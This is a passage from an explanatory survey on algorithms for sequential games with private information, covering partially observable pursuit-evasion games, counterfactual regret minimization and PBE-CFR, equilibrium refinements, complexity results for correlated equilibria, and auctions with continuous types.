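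These games can easily represent private action sets. In *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2016), an evader can move only to positions next to its current one. Only the evader knows where it is, so only it knows its action set, which changes with every move. Private abilities add states to the game. If an intruder's options depend on which of twelve machines it controls, the game has 2¹² = 4,096 states, close to the largest that Horák and colleagues solved. They mention a compact version for one cybersecurity problem that handles larger games but loses the guarantees.

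These games have no last round, which can make questions about them undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case, however long it runs. Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček note in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* that many questions about partially observable stochastic games are undecidable even with discounting. Some remain undecidable with only a single decision-maker. Approximation is still possible with discounting because distant rounds hardly matter. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, all rounds after the 100th together have less than 1% of the total weight.

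### When the defender has secrets too

If the attacker cannot see the defender's alarms, it has to form beliefs about what the defender believes, the defender has to form beliefs about those beliefs, and so on indefinitely. A program can avoid this regress by making each player's strategy depend on everything that player has privately seen, but the number of strategies then grows doubly exponentially with the number of rounds. For example, a player with two actions who receives one of two signals between rounds has 31 possible signal histories over five rounds. A plan chooses an action for each history, so the player has 2³¹ plans, or about two billion, over five rounds and 2¹⁰²³ over ten.

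Several methods use a hypothetical planner who knows both players' strategies. The planner can calculate the probability of every combination of hidden state and private histories, and can use this distribution, called the occupancy state, to solve the game backwards. But neither player knows the occupancy state, because neither knows the other's strategy. A strategy that looks optimal to the planner can therefore be easy to exploit, like the even split in the second round of the two-site game.

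*HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2022) gave the first heuristic search of this kind that provably reaches any chosen accuracy in finite time when both players have private information. Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues (2025), in *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs*, object that planner-based methods need extra bookkeeping to recover usable strategies. In their version, each player tracks the set of all occupancy states consistent with its own choices, whatever the opponent has done. They prove that this conversion preserves the values and equilibria of the original game. On standard test problems with a fixed number of rounds, their algorithm matched or beat existing ones.

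An algorithm can compute beliefs and strategies together when the game has a simple mathematical form. *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* (2026) gives such an algorithm for zero-sum games with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise.

### Learning from regret

The most successful methods for large zero-sum games let two copies of a program play each other and adjust. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, works as follows:

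1. At every information set, the player starts by choosing all its actions equally often.
2. The algorithm calculates what each action would have earned against the opponent's current strategy, compared with what the player's current mix earned. It adds this difference, the action's regret, to a running total.
3. In the next iteration, the player chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total. Actions with negative totals get no weight, and if no total is positive, the player chooses equally again.
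4. After many iterations, the algorithm returns the average of all the strategies.

In the one-round game with types A and B, the defender starts by guarding each site half the time. Type A's even mix earned 1.25, but it would have earned 2 at site 1 and 0.5 at site 2, so its regrets are 0.75 and −0.75. It therefore always strikes site 1 in the second iteration. The defender also updates its strategy after the first iteration and now always guards site 1. Type A earns nothing and would have earned 1 at site 2, so its total regrets become 0.75 and 0.25, and in the third iteration it strikes site 1 three quarters of the time. The current strategies may keep oscillating, but their averages approach the equilibrium, in which A strikes site 1 with probability 0.6 and the defender guards it with probability 0.8.

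"Counterfactual" refers to how the algorithm weights regrets in longer games. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the weight of an information set is the probability that nature and the opponent lead there, leaving out the player's own choices. A player therefore keeps learning about positions that its current strategy avoids. The player's regret for the whole game is at most the sum of its positive local regrets, so reducing each one separately is enough. In the basic version, the average regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T iterations, so making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many iterations.

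Variants of CFR near-optimally solved two-player limit Texas hold'em in 2015 and powered Libratus, which later played the no-limit version at a superhuman level. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) reports these successes along with Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. Obscuro's solver updates the two players' strategies in turn and uses the latest regret to predict the next one. The paper notes that nobody had proved that this procedure converges in general, even in games with a single round.

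Nguyen and colleagues made a small change to regret matching and proved that the resulting method converges. When setting the next strategy, ordinary regret matching counts the latest regret once, the predictive version counts it twice, and theirs counts it one and a half times. In zero-sum games given by a payoff table, the error of the average strategy after T iterations falls in proportion to 1/T, so a tenfold improvement takes only ten times as many iterations. In tests on 15 games with several moves, the corresponding version of CFR was competitive with the leading solvers.

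For game trees, *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025) proves that the total regret of some CFR variants stays below a constant, however long they run. The proof assumes that the game has an equilibrium that reaches every decision point. This assumption fails when, for example, one of the defender's decision points comes after an attack that is never worth making.

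A list of actions that varies with the type causes CFR no difficulty, since the algorithm keeps separate totals at each information set.

### Positions that play never reaches

CFR finds a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game, but the strategy it computes may be poor in situations that the opponent avoids. CFR weights the regrets at each position by the probability that nature and the opponent lead there. If attackers stop probing a network, the defender's regrets about its response to a probe get almost no weight, so the algorithm does little to correct a bad response. Linear programs have the same weakness. In a zero-sum game, this doesn't hurt the defender against an attacker who plays well, but the defender may fail to exploit an attacker's mistake. When payoffs aren't zero-sum, the result can be an equilibrium based on an empty threat.

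Konicki and colleagues designed PBE-CFR to find a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, using Bonanno's definition. They made two main changes to CFR:

- At each information set, the algorithm calculates regrets as if play had already arrived there, using the player's beliefs about its position instead of the probability of getting there. It also gives all iterations equal weight in the final average.
- After each iteration, it updates the beliefs. It uses Bayes' rule at information sets that the current strategies reach. At the others, it ranks the positions by plausibility and divides the probability equally among the most plausible ones.

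They prove that in two-player zero-sum games the result is sequentially rational in the limit. After T iterations, no player can gain more than Δm/√T by changing one action at an information set, where Δ is the range of payoffs and m is the number of actions at that set. With two actions and payoffs from 0 to 4, the possible gain is at most 0.01 after 640,000 iterations. The time per iteration is proportional to the size of the tree and grows at most with the square of the largest number of actions.

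There is no such proof for other payoffs, so Konicki and colleagues ran experiments. They used about 1,200 games derived from a card game with three rounds and about 800 from a version with four. Payoffs were random and of the order of 10. For each solution they recorded the most that any player could gain by changing one action at one information set, and averaged this figure over the games:

| Iterations | Three-round version | Four-round version |
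|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0104 | 0.0113 |
| 1,000 | 0.0080 | 0.0099 |
| 2,000 | 0.0078 | 0.0097 |
| 5,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0096 |

The errors are about a thousandth of a typical payoff, but they hardly fall after the first thousand iterations. An error proportional to 1/√T, where T is the number of iterations, would fall by more than half between 1,000 and 5,000 iterations. The results are therefore evidence of a good approximation in these games, but not of convergence to an exact equilibrium. PBE-CFR usually took longer than ordinary CFR, but the running times were of the same order of magnitude.

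The test games also differ from those in which an attacker hides its type. In each round nature draws an outcome that neither player sees, so the players form beliefs about that outcome rather than about each other's private information. In a separate experiment, which included a bargaining game with private valuations, Konicki and colleagues used PBE-CFR to decide which strategies to add to a simplified model of a larger game. PBE-CFR had no clear advantage over ordinary CFR in the bargaining game, but it mostly did better in another version of the card game.

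Dividing beliefs equally can affect which equilibrium remains. In the earlier probing game, if nobody is expected to probe and both kinds of probe are equally plausible, an equal division puts the chance that a prober is serious at 1/2. When a lockdown causes the defender little loss, that chance is high enough to support the equilibrium in which nobody probes, whereas the prior of 1/5 is too low.

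When action sets are private, the defender's beliefs can depend on how the model represents unavailable actions. Suppose casual attackers cannot probe. A model that lists only each type's real actions contains no position in which a casual attacker has probed, so the defender knows that a probe comes from a serious attacker. Harsanyi's reduction includes that position and attaches a penalty to it, so dividing belief equally between the two types could still give it a probability of 1/2. In sequential games, an action can prove that the attacker has a certain ability, and listing only real actions preserves that evidence automatically.

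Equilibria with stricter rules about beliefs are harder to compute. Sequential equilibrium requires beliefs that small mistakes could produce, but its definition doesn't give a way to construct those mistakes. In *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium*, Cao and Dang (2025) describe checking this condition as a computational challenge and replace the condition with a system of polynomial equations. Their algorithm solves an easy artificial game, then gradually changes that game into the real one, tracking how the solution changes.

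Proper equilibrium, a demanding refinement of Nash equilibrium, can be computed in polynomial time in two-player zero-sum games. It requires that a worse mistake be much less likely than a milder one. Describing the allowed probabilities directly means considering every ranking of the actions, and ten actions have more than 3.6 million rankings. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) instead adds m² variables at an information set with m actions, or 100 when there are ten, so the extended sequence form remains polynomial in size.

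### Payoffs that are not zero-sum

When the players' payoffs are not opposed, the linear program no longer applies, and the average strategies that CFR produces need not be an equilibrium. Computing an equilibrium is then already hard in games with one move, and researchers have compared how much harder it becomes with several. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2025) completed much of this comparison, and their later work added to it. In the table, the mediator of a correlated equilibrium recommends complete strategies before play begins, and a "good" equilibrium is one in which the players' total payoff exceeds a given level.

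| Task | One round, payoffs listed in full | Game tree |
|---|---|---|
| Find a Nash equilibrium, two players | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |
| Find a Nash equilibrium, three or more players | FixP-complete | FixP-complete |
| Decide whether a good Nash equilibrium exists, two players | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Find a correlated equilibrium | polynomial time | in PPAD |
| Decide whether a good correlated equilibrium exists | polynomial time | NP-hard for two players, EXPTIME-hard for many |

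The complexity class FixP covers problems whose solutions are fixed points of algebraic functions. With three or more players, the equilibrium probabilities may be irrational, so a program can only approximate them. In such games, deciding whether a good Nash equilibrium exists is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

For a defender and a single attacker, adding rounds and private types doesn't change the complexity class of finding a Nash equilibrium, because the sequence form avoids the exponentially large table of complete strategies. Private action sets don't change the class either, because Harsanyi's reduction turns them into ordinary payoffs, but they make the input larger by adding types.

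An algorithm that finds one equilibrium may miss another that is better for the defender. In the version of the probing game where a lockdown causes little loss, the defender loses 0.6 in some equilibria and nothing in another. An algorithm that returns one of the worse equilibria does not reveal that the better one exists. Because finding a good equilibrium is computationally hard, there is probably no fast general method to check for one.

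Correlated equilibria are easier to compute than Nash equilibria in one-round games, but researchers were surprised to find that the reverse holds in game trees. Opponents rarely share the mediator that a correlated equilibrium requires, but the best such equilibrium is still useful as a lower limit on what a defender can get by committing to a strategy. Cheval and colleagues constructed game trees of moderate size in which every optimal correlated equilibrium mixes over exponentially many combinations of strategies. They proved that deciding whether a good correlated equilibrium exists is at least as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. In 2026, Horn strengthened this to EXPTIME-hardness for games with many players, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without relying on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

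Finding any correlated equilibrium of a game tree, with no condition on its quality, was a well-known open problem. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, placed it in PPAD in November 2026. Their method has three steps:

1. It finds an approximate Nash equilibrium.
2. It uses this to select a small set of strategy combinations, whose number is at most about the square of the number of possible endings.
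3. It solves a linear program for exact probabilities on those combinations.

They also proved that the problem is PPAD-complete, even for two players, if the answer must stay within certain limits of this size. No one yet knows whether a polynomial-time method exists without such a limit.

A mediator can also make recommendations one at a time, as each player reaches an information set. An algorithm can find an equilibrium of this kind in polynomial time. Finding the best one also takes polynomial time in two-player games without chance moves. That result does not cover games with private types, because drawing a type is a chance move. With general chance moves, finding the best equilibrium is NP-hard.

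### Types on a continuous scale

So far the attacker has had a finite list of types. In an auction, a bidder's type is often the value it places on an item, and both the value and the bid could be any number in a range. Suppose three bidders compete for two identical items, sold one after the other. Each wants one item, the highest bidder wins and pays its bid, and values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the standard equilibrium, bidders offer a third of their value in the first round and half of it in the second. A winning first bid of 0.25 reveals that the winner's value was 0.75 and that both remaining bidders have lower values. In this equilibrium, no one bids above 1/3 in the first round, so Bayes' rule does not determine what to believe after such a bid.

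There are infinitely many possible winning bids, and each leads to a different second round. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Sequential Auctions with Verification* (Thoma, Bosshard and Seuken, 2023) makes the problem finite by dividing the range of values into intervals and having all the types in an interval make the same bid. Only finitely many public beliefs can then arise from equilibrium play. The algorithm adds the public belief to the state of the auction and fixes a rule for beliefs after unexpected bids. It then works backwards, finding a Bayes-Nash equilibrium in each round by repeatedly replacing the bidders' strategies with better replies.

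The intervals introduce an error, and the auction may not have an exact equilibrium in pure strategies. Thoma and colleagues therefore add a verification step that calculates an upper limit on what any type could gain by deviating after any history of the original auction. The method reproduced known equilibria and found strategies for a new auction of combinations of items.

Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler (2023), in *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests*, train neural networks by reinforcement learning. Each network maps a bidder's value and observations to a bid, and the networks improve by playing against one another. The learning algorithms were designed for a single learner in a stable environment and can fail to converge in games, but in these experiments they found the known equilibria of sequential auctions, elimination contests and price competition between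 a leader and a follower. When Pieroth and colleagues dropped assumptions that make the mathematics manageable, such as independent types and indifference to risk, they found approximate equilibria in models for which none had been known, including an equilibrium in which identical bidders behave differently.

Verifying even an approximate Bayes-Nash equilibrium is NP-hard in some auctions, according to a proof cited by Pieroth and colleagues. Their verifier divides types and actions into a grid and simulates play to estimate how much a player could gain by deviating. They prove that the estimate's error shrinks with finer grids and larger samples if the strategies change smoothly with the type. The computation required grows quickly with the number of stages and the dimensions of each choice, so the method suits games with few stages and simple actions.

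Thoma and colleagues limit how much each type can gain by deviating after every history, while Pieroth and colleagues look for strategies that are best on average before the players learn their types. With the second method, a rare type's strategy can still be far from optimal because it has little effect on the average.

Private action sets conflict with the smoothness assumption. Suppose an attacker's type is its skill, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and only attackers above 0.55 can open a certain lock. Their behaviour may then change abruptly at 0.55. A grid might divide skill into intervals of 0.1 and treat everyone in an interval like its least skilled member. It would then misclassify attackers between 0.55 and 0.6, a twentieth of the total, as unable to open the lock. Placing an interval boundary at 0.55 removes this error, but the defender must know how much skill the lock requires.
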